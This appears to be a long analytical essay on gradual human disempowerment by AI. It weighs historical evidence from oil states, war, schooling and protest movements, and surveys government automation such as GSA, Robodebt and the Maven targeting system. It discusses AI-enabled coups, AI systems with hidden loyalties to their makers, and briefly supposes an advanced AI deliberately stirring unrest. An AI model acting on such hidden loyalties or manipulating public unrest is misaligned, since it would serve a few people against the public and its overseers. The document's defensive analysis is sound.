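The public plays a very small part in these arguments. Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes gradual disempowerment less plausible. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

Jedlička's main criticism is that gradual scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, which makes a change larger, as when a company uses what it saves by replacing workers to lobby against regulation. Balancing feedback counteracts a change. For example, the company's former workers may organise and elect a government that restricts automation, slowing the next round of replacements. He argues that any forecast that leaves out balancing feedback will make a trend look more certain than it is.

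He gives historical examples of people resisting machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effect of these attacks was often short-lived. The cases are good evidence that people resist when machines threaten their livelihoods, but they give little reason to expect that resistance to succeed.

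Jedlička's examples of more recent resistance include hunger strikes against the development of advanced AI, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. He does not think current protests are large enough to stop AI from spreading. But he expects them to grow, partly because AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were.

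The screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed them. If AI could write every script, the writers could still picket or campaign for a new law, but they could not stop production by striking. Timing therefore matters more than whether people object. Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolt, but they expect that by then the state would have AI-assisted security forces that could suppress it.

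Jedlička's answer to the problem of timing is that people respond to what they believe is happening, and may respond before it happens. He compares this to a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, it hardly matters politically whether bad management was the real cause. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change how companies develop it or how governments regulate it. A prediction that machines will take over could therefore help to prevent a takeover, by provoking opposition while people still have jobs and can strike.

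Early opposition can also come from inside a company. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a form of balancing feedback, since failed tests led to less deployment. But the tests were the reported reason for the decision, so the case does not show that public resistance works.

Some people would support the machines. Jedlička expects the employees, suppliers and investors of AI companies, whose incomes depend on further expansion, to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". People may also become attached to the machines. He describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots at home that could not speak, and treated them as a source of comfort when their mothers were away. Other people may react against machines that seem to limit their freedom. He expects these opposing reactions to feed political conflict, but cannot say which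 side would win.

Countries are also adopting AI in different ways. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a longer tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both the economy and public debate. Jedlička therefore finds it unlikely that one process would disempower everyone. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition would hurt countries that adopt AI more slowly. But such a country might survive for a long time with a weaker economy, as many do now, and voters elsewhere would be able to see from its example what they had given up.

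Jedlička does not claim that resistance would save people. A government that crushed a revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. Events might follow the gradual scenario for years before any unrest broke out, and social scientists are bad at predicting revolutions. He adds that a very advanced AI system might predict them better, and might deliberately cause unrest. He also warns against taking comfort from societies' recovery from earlier technological shocks, since none of those shocks involved machines more intelligent than people.

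### Safeguards that would keep power divided

Forethought proposes rules that would make a coup difficult even if nobody revolted. It says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, AI systems should follow the law, and no single person should command enough military AI to seize power. Each rule copies a protection that human armies provide today.

Buying from several suppliers is a defence against hidden loyalties. Suppose an army buys its robots from four companies, and there is a 5% chance that any one company's robots secretly serve its chief executive. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four companies' robots have a hidden loyalty is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. But if all four companies build their robots on the same AI model, and any hidden loyalty would be in that model, the chance is still 5%. The government would therefore also have to check where each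 company's software came from.

A law-following robot would refuse an order to surround parliament. Forethought wants developers to require AI systems to follow the law, both in the documents that define how the systems should behave and in contracts with governments. It also wants AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into another system. But these rules would replace only part of the protection that human soldiers provide, because a soldier can also refuse an order that is legal but cruel. A robot that followed only the law would enforce a cruel law as readily as a good one, so a president who controlled the legislature could change the law first and then give the order.

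A safe limit on how much one person can command is hard to set. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, usually several hundred soldiers each, when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In an army of 100,000 robots, a limit of 10% per commander would still give each one 10,000, which is more than many successful plotters had. The limit would therefore have to be very low, or the other robots would need clear instructions to stop an illegal seizure of power. But robots allowed to act against their commanders could do so by mistake.

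Other proposals are meant to stop a few people from having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent bodies, and to protect them with security that even senior executives cannot bypass. Auditors could then use AI as capable as the developer's own to search for hidden loyalties. The legislature should have its own technical experts, so that it does not depend on the executive for information about what government AI can do. Governments should also avoid merging the leading projects into one unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

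Forethought admits that a leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these protections first, but argues that he could not remove all of them alone, especially limits the supplier had built into the software. Some leaders might also never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity. And leaders have a reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows whether he or a rival would be the first to control such an army.

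The same safeguards would do less to limit competition between states. Dividing command among many people slows decisions, and a government that expects a missile in three minutes may decide the delay is too dangerous. Rivals would also have to accept similar limits and allow inspections, which brings back the problem of letting another country's AI examine one's own. Within a single country, the rules are easiest to enforce before the army automates, because human soldiers can still refuse to help a leader who breaks them.

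## Do governments serve people because they need them?

The dependence argument rests on the claim that governments opened schools, paid pensions and extended the vote largely because they needed people's money, work and military service. No state has ever done without people, so nobody can test the claim directly. But some states have needed their people much less than others, and in some states that need has grown or shrunk over time.

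### When a ruler gives way

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of how rulers bargain with the people they rule. In the model's simplest version, a ruler makes a concession when refusing would cause unrest that would harm him more than the concession would.

Suppose a state has revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from labour. Its people demand clinics that would cost 30, and threaten a general strike that would halve the revenue from labour. The strike would cost the ruler 40, so he builds the clinics, even if he doesn't care about anyone's health. Later, machines take over most jobs and labour yields only 10. The same strike would now cost him 5, so he refuses to build the clinics.

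In general, he concedes if

s × L > C

where L is the revenue from labour, s is the share of it that a strike would destroy, and C is the cost of the concession. With s at 0.5 and C at 30, the turning point is L = 60. People would therefore lose this dispute well before machines had replaced everyone, perhaps while they still brought in more than half of the state's revenue. After that, they could win only smaller demands. When labour yields 10, a strike can win anything that costs less than 5.

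But machines might also make the state much richer. If total revenue grows to 500, the clinics take only 6% of it, down from 30%. A ruler who thinks only about strikes still refuses to fund them, because 5 is less than 30. But a ruler who has a little sympathy for his people, or likes to be popular, might pay 6% when he would never have paid 30%.

The ruler also has more to lose. Suppose that refusing to build the clinics risks a revolution, which would cost him a year's revenue. Leaving strikes aside, the clinics were worth building at the old revenue only if they removed at least a 30% risk of revolution. At the new, higher revenue, removing a 6% risk is enough. A ruler whose robot army could put down any revolt would not face this risk, so the clinics would depend on his goodwill.

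Generosity costs the ruler little here only because clinics have a fixed price. If people wanted 30% of revenue instead, the concession would now cost 150. The model therefore gives more reason to hope that a rich ruler would meet people's basic needs than that he would give them a constant share of revenue.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers' promises are hard to believe because unrest does not last. A ruler can promise clinics during protests and close them once the crowd has gone home. People know this, so they may not settle for a promise. On their account, European elites extended the vote because it gave people a lasting say over taxes and spending, which made the concession believable. The vote has often outlasted the unrest that won it, but until now people have always been able to cause more unrest.

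The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested part of this theory on the Swing Riots, which broke out in England between the elections of 1830 and 1831. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each constituency and found that those with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform. The riots frightened people with power into making a concession, the Reform Act of 1832, but the Act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men. Most farm labourers, the group that had rioted, had to wait until 1884.

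### What oil did to dictatorships

If rulers listen to people because they need tax revenue, oil money should make them listen less. Michael Ross, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) and concluded that oil makes dictatorships last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. An analysis combining 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

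The usual explanation is that oil lets a ruler keep taxes low and spending high, so he can buy off rivals and give everyone else less to complain about. Ross describes a field experiment on how taxes affect the public, conducted with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. Villagers in the taxation group monitored their officials more closely, while those in the windfall group did not. People may therefore watch a government partly because they feel they are paying for it. A state funded by machines could escape this scrutiny and no longer have to fear a tax strike.

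The objection to most of this research is that oil states differ from other states in many ways. A country with weak courts, for example, might end up with both a dictator and no industry except oil, even if the oil did nothing to keep him in power. To address this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

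In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They argued that comparing a country only with its own past is not enough, because much of the world became more democratic after the 1970s. An oil state that became slightly freer over those years could still have fallen far behind similar states without oil.

They also pointed out that for most of the period since 1800, rulers did not get the oil money. No country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from production outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, this raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil strengthens dictators by giving them money, this effect should have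 begun only then.

The yearly chance of becoming democratic fits this timing:

| Oil income per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| $100 or more | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| $500 or more | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil had about a 56% chance of becoming democratic at some point in those 22 years. The chance was about 29% for one with at least $100 of oil income per person and about 15% for one with at least $500.

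The change around 1980 is good evidence for the dependence argument, because oil had little visible effect on democracy until rulers controlled the money. Andersen and Ross admit that 1980 might look like an arbitrary dividing line, but they got similar results with several later years. But they estimate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

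Ross also responds to the suggestion that dictatorship leads to oil production rather than the reverse. Companies prefer to drill where their investments are safe, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no effect on politics, we should therefore expect dictatorships to produce less of it.

Later sceptics accept that oil has effects but doubt that they are the same everywhere. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that since the early 1980s Latin American oil producers have become democratic, Middle Eastern ones have remained autocratic, and most African ones have moved some way towards democracy and then stalled. They argue that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there the comparison is misleading because oil helped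 tiny Gulf principalities survive as independent states. Similar places without oil mostly became parts of larger countries, so they do not appear in the data as small states that might have become democratic. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no curse, and they think oil may even have helped some new democracies to last.

They attribute the differences between regions to the institutions and alliances that rulers had to work with. If they are right, a ruler can ignore the people more easily when his money does not come from them, but whether he does so depends on who else can stop him.

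### What happened when the oil ran down

If governments serve people because they need them, they should become more responsive when they start to need them again. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. It compared each country's democracy score with the trend among all 36.

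The scores showed no unusual trend in the ten years before the peak. Fifteen years after it, they had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend, or about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Ten years after their peaks, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic than before.

The order of events also fits the theory. In the 27 countries with suitable data, government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of GDP after ten years. Pro-democracy protests increased over the first six or seven years, and elections became more competitive. State violence did not change at first, but fell sharply after about ten years. Andersen and colleagues infer that governments were either unwilling or unable to crack down on the protests.

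This is probably the closest historical case to automation in reverse, but the evidence has weaknesses. Something else may have happened in these countries around the time production peaked, although the researchers think this unlikely, and with only 36 countries, differences between groups of them are hard to measure. The oil states also remained much less democratic than countries without oil, so although losing the money made their rulers more responsive, it did not undo the effects of having had it for decades.

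### Norway was already a democracy

Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, more than half a century after all its adults gained the vote. Voters, courts and newspapers could already influence what the government did with the money. Douglas and Duvenaud cite Norway as a country whose democratic norms were mature enough for it to use oil wealth for the public good.

Wider research suggests that oil wealth affects a country differently if it is already a democracy. Ross finds good evidence that oil keeps dictators in power, but mixed evidence about its effect on democracies. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies but harms poor ones with weak institutions. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when machines begin to replace their workers.

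A country may not need a long democratic history to stay democratic while relying on oil money. Timor-Leste was poor and recently devastated by violence when it became independent in 2002, and its leaders already knew about its oil. The state has relied largely on oil money since, yet voters have peacefully replaced their governments several times. Its main parties believed in democracy, and none was strong enough to dominate the others.

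Even so, money that does not come from local people can weaken elections. Ross describes seven studies of regions within countries, including Brazil, India and the United States, in which windfalls tended to keep local officials in office longer. In Brazil, larger payments from the federal government also led to less educated candidates for mayor. When the payments rose by 10%, random audits found 10 to 12 percentage points more corruption. Elections in these towns seem to have done less to keep officials honest.

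Norway's experience is also weak evidence about a state that needs nobody. Most of the government's revenue still comes from outside the oil industry and depends largely on people who work and spend. Habit and law might well keep Norway democratic if machines supplied 95% of the revenue, but this has not been tested, because the government still depends on its people.

### War, taxes and the vote

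The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war built the modern European state. Rulers needed money and soldiers to fight one another, but people resisted being taxed and recruited. Rulers often found it easier to bargain with them than to use force every time. Over centuries, these bargains helped produce parliaments and legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly to support their claim that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens.

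In Tilly's own account, rulers did not always bargain with the people they needed. In trading states such as the Dutch Republic, rulers borrowed from and taxed merchants who could move their money elsewhere, so they had to consult them. Russia's rulers needed their peasants at least as much, but they let landlords bind the peasants to the land and took what they wanted by force. Slavery is an even clearer case, because slave owners depended almost completely on the labour of people they gave no rights. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse and if forcing them would be harder than bargaining with them.

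Douglas and Duvenaud say that governments often traded rights for military service. Military service may explain when some groups got the vote, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. In 1918, at the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia introduced conscription in 1814, and from 1849 to 1918 it used a voting system that gave far more weight to people who paid more tax. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without asking them to fight.

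The later decline of mass armies is a better test. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from young men when it no longer needed them as soldiers.

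Taxes on the rich changed much more. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries which raised mass armies for the world wars increased their top tax rates by more than other countries did. They argue that conscripting ordinary people made it seem fair to tax the rich more. The top rate of income tax in the United States was 94% in 1944 and 28% in 1988. Many other things changed in those decades, so the end of mass armies cannot explain the whole fall. But the contrast suggests that when people lose one kind of leverage, they may keep their formal rights but have a weaker claim on other people's money. Governments still needed these citizens as workers and taxpayers. If machines replaced them in those roles too, citizens would have less leverage to protect their right to vote.

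### Schools came before the vote

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan used data on 109 countries over about two hundred years to test whether governments provide schools because voters demand them. She found that becoming a democracy had, on average, little or no effect on the proportion of children in primary school. In about three quarters of the countries, most children already had access to primary education before democracy arrived.

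Dictators must therefore have had their own reasons to build schools. In later research on Europe and Latin America, Paglayan found that governments tended to expand primary education after civil wars, as Chile's did after a civil war in 1859. She argues that frightened elites wanted to teach children to obey.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan's work to support the view that mass education was a response to the state's dependence on its citizens and its need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Her findings support a version of that view, because a ruler who fears rebellion needs people to cooperate. But a state can invest heavily in people it needs without doing what they want. The schools she describes taught children to read and may have made them better off, but often their main purpose was to make people easier to govern.

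This makes it harder to predict what would happen to schools after automation. A government that no longer needed skilled workers might still teach children in order to make them obedient citizens. It might stop teaching them if drones could control a rebellious population, or if AI could persuade people more cheaply than teachers could. Children could then also lose benefits of education that rulers did not intend. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in schooling by the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan helped both countries become democracies two generations later.

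### When soldiers change sides

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. About 53% of the mostly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because large peaceful crowds are more likely to win over soldiers and police, who may recognise their neighbours and have less to fear from them. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides.

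Soldiers like to join the winning side, so defection is partly a result of success as well as a cause of it. Still, it is hard to explain how some unarmed crowds defeated governments with tanks unless at least some soldiers refused to use the tanks.

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to keep their presidents in power. Bahrain's security forces stayed loyal to the king and crushed the protests, with support from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many recruits from abroad. A ruler can therefore make refusal less likely by hiring people who have few ties to those they may have to shoot, even without robots, which would have no such ties.

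Refusal can also fail because too few people join in. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government removed and imprisoned him, his army entered the city under other officers, and the massacre went ahead. A ruler with enough machines would not need another general to replace one who refused.

Rulers with oil money still depend on their soldiers. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) found that oil money protects dictators mainly against rivals who want to set up their own dictatorship, and that it increases military spending, which may deter coups. Ross reports that later work by the same researchers also found that oil had made democratic transitions less likely since 1980. A ruler who buys his army's loyalty could still lose it if the army wants more money or gets a better offer, while a ruler with loyal machines could keep the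 money.

### How far an AI-funded state would resemble an oil state

History gives fairly good support to the claim that rulers grant people more say when they need something people can refuse to provide, but much less to the claim that this need explains most of what governments do for people. Ross cites evidence that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spend more on social programmes, even though this revenue also helps them stay in power. Oil states are therefore better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

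The Gulf monarchies show that a state doesn't always treat people better when it needs them more. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work. The economy could hardly function without them, but they have few rights, and the government can deport anyone who causes trouble. Citizens do much less of the work and live far better. It helps that they are few, belong to the same community as their rulers and hold many of the government jobs. Citizens of an automated state might live like this too, with machines in place of the foreign workers. But a ruler can support a small group of privileged citizens more easily than a whole population, at least until the machines have made him very rich.

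Fear of revolt also explains some of the generosity of oil states. As the Arab uprisings spread in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A reliable robot army would remove this motive, so comparing automated states to oil states may be too optimistic.

In other ways, the comparison with oil states may be too pessimistic. The United States, which has many of the leading AI companies, was a democracy long before it had any AI revenue, so it is more like Norway than Saudi Arabia. The same is not true of China. An automated economy might also produce far more wealth than oil has, which would make it easier to afford to look after everyone.

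The effect would depend largely on who received the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took control of the profits. If AI companies kept most of their profits, the government would still have to raise money from other people, although the companies might become powerful enough to influence it. If the government taxed the companies heavily and paid everyone an income from the proceeds, it would be in much the same position as the oil states after the 1970s.

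The experiment in Indonesia suggests a possible compromise. The government could pay people the money and then tax some of it back, so that they would notice how the government spent their taxes. This might make them watch their rulers more closely, but it would give them little power to refuse the tax, because the government could stop the payments to anyone who withheld it.

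## How much of the state's work machines do now

In late 2026, every government still relied on human staff, and most governments outside the oil states got most of their revenue from human work. Many had announced plans to automate large parts of their administration, and several had used AI in war and policing. Journalists often describe announced systems as if they were already working, or working systems as if their results had been measured, so it helps to trace the best-known claims to their sources.

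### The cuts came before the software

The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods, manages buildings and runs shared technology for the rest of the federal government. According to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, the GSA announced in April 2026 that it would automate a million working hours a year, after cutting nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. If an employee works 2,000 hours a year, a million hours is the work of 500 people.

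The actual plan, set out in GSA's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), is smaller. It aims to shift a million hours to more valuable work over two fiscal years, or about 250 full-time posts. The target also includes hours that GSA saves by dropping a requirement or simplifying a procedure, which don't show that a machine can do an official's job. In June, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, claimed about 400,000 hours from automation and another 500,000 from employees pointing out work that GSA could drop or simplify, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026).

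Even the 400,000 hours are uncertain. In April, Lynch described the same number as hours that GSA had "identified", according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). By June, he was describing them as hours it had "been able to unlock". He linked them to a rise in the share of employees who regularly use AI, from 15% to 70%, but that doesn't measure how much work the tools do. GSA labels some of its earlier savings figures as unaudited estimates that it made before the projects began.

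The staff cuts came before the automation. GSA writes in the playbook that agencies have already shrunk their workforces and must now handle the remaining work. Lynch said in April that the aim was to "not replace people", and that freeing up their time would help with GSA's existing staffing problems. GSA had roughly 12,000 employees before the cuts, so a 40% reduction would be nearly 5,000 people. The automation target would make up for about a twentieth of them.

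Official figures in MeriTalk's *GSA Unveils Elimination, Optimization, and Automation Handbook* show that 434,329 federal employees have left since 20 January 2025. This number includes retirements and resignations and does not subtract new hires. It is evidence that a government can remove many officials quickly, but not that software has taken over their work.

GSA's buyers are a good test because buying is largely paperwork. The agency lost 30% of its purchasing staff in 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA procurement leader says ‘community readiness’ poses challenge to acquisition overhaul*. Jeffrey Koses, a senior procurement executive at GSA, still considered it an open question how AI would change a contracting officer's job. He also worried about companies filing legal protests that cited cases AI had made up. In November 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with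 an entry-level emphasis* (Robles, 2026) reported that GSA's purchasing arm wanted to recruit again. A thousand new employees would work about 2 million hours a year, four times the annual rate of the whole automation target. GSA would have little reason to hire them if software could do the work.

Automation seems to have played a larger part in an older case. Between 2018 and 2020, GSA's finance office stopped hiring for 24 months, simplified its procedures and built more than 20 programs to do routine tasks. As people left and GSA cancelled vacancies, the office shrank from 450 full-time posts to 343. GSA reports that the smaller office did better work and that the share of funds it certified on time rose from 87.7% to 95.9%. But GSA also says the hiring freeze gave employees an added incentive to automate. Here too, the freeze was not a result of automation.

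One of the savings came from abolishing second reviews of financial records, which GSA considered redundant because they had found no discrepancies. This may well have been sensible, but reviews that find nothing may still deter cheating, and the office would learn this only after ending them.

GSA's wider plans are at an early stage. It wants to build on Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, to give people a single point of access to all federal services. It has signed 24 agreements with agencies to use its platform for testing AI, and 40 more are in preparation, according to Lynch's *GSA to publish 'Elimination, Optimization and Automation' playbook for government agencies* (Government Executive, 2026). GSA's head, Edward Forst, described the work as "just catching up to yesterday" in *GSA playing catch-up with industry on AI and tech, agency head says* (FedScoop, 2026). In October,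 he said that the first year had been one of experimentation, according to *GSA Shifts From Experimentation to Faster Execution, Forst Says* (MeriTalk, 2026). The clearest sign of faster service comes from Veterans Affairs, which now decides simple matters within hours, one of its officials told a June conference.

### Digital officials in other countries

Some governments have announced much bolder plans. In January 2025, Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, committed 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to automating all of its government processes by 2027. It expected the plan to create more than 5,000 jobs. Automating a ministry would be awkward for a Gulf ruler, because government jobs are one of the main ways he shares oil money with citizens. He could keep paying people who had no work to do, but then he would be paying them only for their loyalty.

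In February 2025, the Futian district of Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The district gave each one a human guardian who is responsible for what it does. It claimed that the digital employees cut the time needed to check documents by 90%, but that figure does not measure how many clerks the district could do without.

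Albania has gone furthest, in name, toward replacing officials with machines. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as the minister who would keep corruption out of public contracts. Savage Minds quotes an IT specialist who calls Diella "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system" and points out that nobody knows what data it relies on. Rama is legally responsible for Diella, so in practice it is a tool for him to use and perhaps to blame when things go wrong.

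Estonia pays some family benefits to parents who have never applied for them, because its databases already show that a child has been born. No clerk handles the claim, so none can lose it or demand a bribe. This works best for benefits with simple rules.

Savage Minds also says Estonia has AI-assisted judges for small claims, but the Estonian justice ministry stated in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge. China's "smart courts" use AI much more heavily, to draft documents, sort evidence, find similar cases and recommend outcomes. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court told judges that AI could assist them but that they must make the decisions themselves. Judges can still lose discretion under this rule. A judge who has to justify every departure from the recommended sentence and has forty cases waiting will probably depart from it less often.

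### Robodebt, and who corrected it

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a government removing officials' discretion on a large scale. From 2016, a program that did not use AI compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with their annual income in tax office records. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the program divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

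Suppose a waitress earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims unemployment benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no income. The program spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. It calculates that she was entitled to almost no benefit and sends her a bill to repay the money.

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such cases a year themselves, sometimes by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, Centrelink started about 20,000 a week. An official who read the waitress's file could have seen the mistake in a minute, but the scheme saved money by not having anyone look. The waitress now had to prove that she owed nothing, perhaps with payslips from a restaurant that had closed years earlier.

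People inside the state objected early. Some Centrelink employees complained to their managers, and in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his decisions, but it kept the scheme running for everyone else. It conceded that a debt calculated this way was unlawful only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. In 2020, it agreed to refund A$721 million. Voters replaced the government in 2022, and the new one set up a royal commission, which in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

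Correcting the scheme took more than three years and came too late for some people, but it worked. It depended on employees who gave evidence, legal aid lawyers, judges, journalists and voters. If computer programs had done most of those jobs, the scheme might have lasted much longer.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that even courts run by people will be unable to hold advanced AI to account. He thinks the distinction between legal and illegal behaviour cannot apply to an autonomous system, because it is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. Robodebt is evidence against this where the state uses the system. The Federal Court could decide whether the government had a lawful basis for demanding the money without having to punish a program, and it could ask the same question about a debt calculated by a neural network.

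Some of Veitch's other concerns are harder to answer. Governments and their suppliers often keep their methods secret, and a system becomes harder to withdraw as more of the state relies on it. Robodebt was unusually easy to correct because anyone could explain the error with a pocket calculator, and the government could stop averaging incomes without interrupting anybody's benefits.

### Five thousand targets a day

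The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which puts many kinds of intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets and weapons. The software company Palantir built most of the system. Savage Minds reports that Maven raised the number of targets from fewer than 100 a day to more than 5,000 a day during the 2026 war with Iran. It attributes this to comments made to *Wired* by an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images.

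The figure of 5,000 targets probably comes from a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports what an unnamed NGA official told her. The official said that computer vision had already made targeting ten times as fast, and that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, made it five times as fast again. Together, these multipliers turn 100 targets into 5,000, so the figure seems to be one official's estimate of how many targets the system could handle.

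The published number of strikes is much lower. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and about 6,000 in the first ten days, an average of 600 a day and roughly an eighth of the claimed rate. Maven may have proposed many more targets than American forces attacked, since the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, bombs and commanders' decisions. During the war in Ukraine, American officers used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

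Named officials made more modest claims. The NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in May 2025 that Maven had substantially shortened targeting times in exercises (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). He also said it had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year (Defense Daily, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*).

The best evidence of displacement comes from American army exercises in 2023 and 2024. A team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 presumably relied on engineers and contractors who weren't counted. But even if the true reduction in staff was much smaller than a hundredfold, it would still be large.

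Much of what Maven does is work that people weren't doing before. In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its satellite images. Before Maven, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. The number of people using Maven has also risen, from about 20,000 in May 2025 to perhaps 80,000, although CSIS gets the second figure by assuming that Palantir's past growth rate continued.

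People still check the software's object labels, choose targets and order strikes, but how carefully they do so varies. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." More than half of the detections by Maven's algorithms were wrong when the military first used them, so an officer working this way then would have approved many mistakes. The algorithms have improved, but such quick approval does little to catch the remaining errors.

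A smaller team is also less likely to include someone who refuses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that any one person will refuse to help with an unlawful attack or reveal it to the press. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). In a staff of 2,000, it is almost certain. People in the same unit influence one another, so the real difference is probably smaller, but a government could remove most of this protection without replacing everyone in a targeting cell. A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to drop limits on using the company's AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers.

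### Drones still need soldiers

For 2027, the Pentagon has requested $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and another $58.5 billion for AI that helps commanders direct their forces, according to Kraus. These are requests, so they don't show what the Pentagon already has. The first category also includes machines that a person steers from a distance, which move soldiers away from the front but still need them as operators.

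Savage Minds notes that the US armed forces have shrunk by 64% since 1968, but nearly all of this happened before Project Maven began. The end of the draft and the end of the Cold War explain the decline much better than AI does.

Ukraine offers the best evidence of machines replacing soldiers. Manson estimated that Ukraine and Russia would each produce about four million drones in 2026, or 11,000 a day. Drones watch the front line, drop explosives, carry supplies and do much of the killing. They have probably allowed Ukraine to hold ground with fewer soldiers. But people fly most of them, often over a video link that the enemy can jam, and other people have to build, repair and launch them. Ukraine still has to draft soldiers. In 2024, two years into the full-scale war, it lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of troops.

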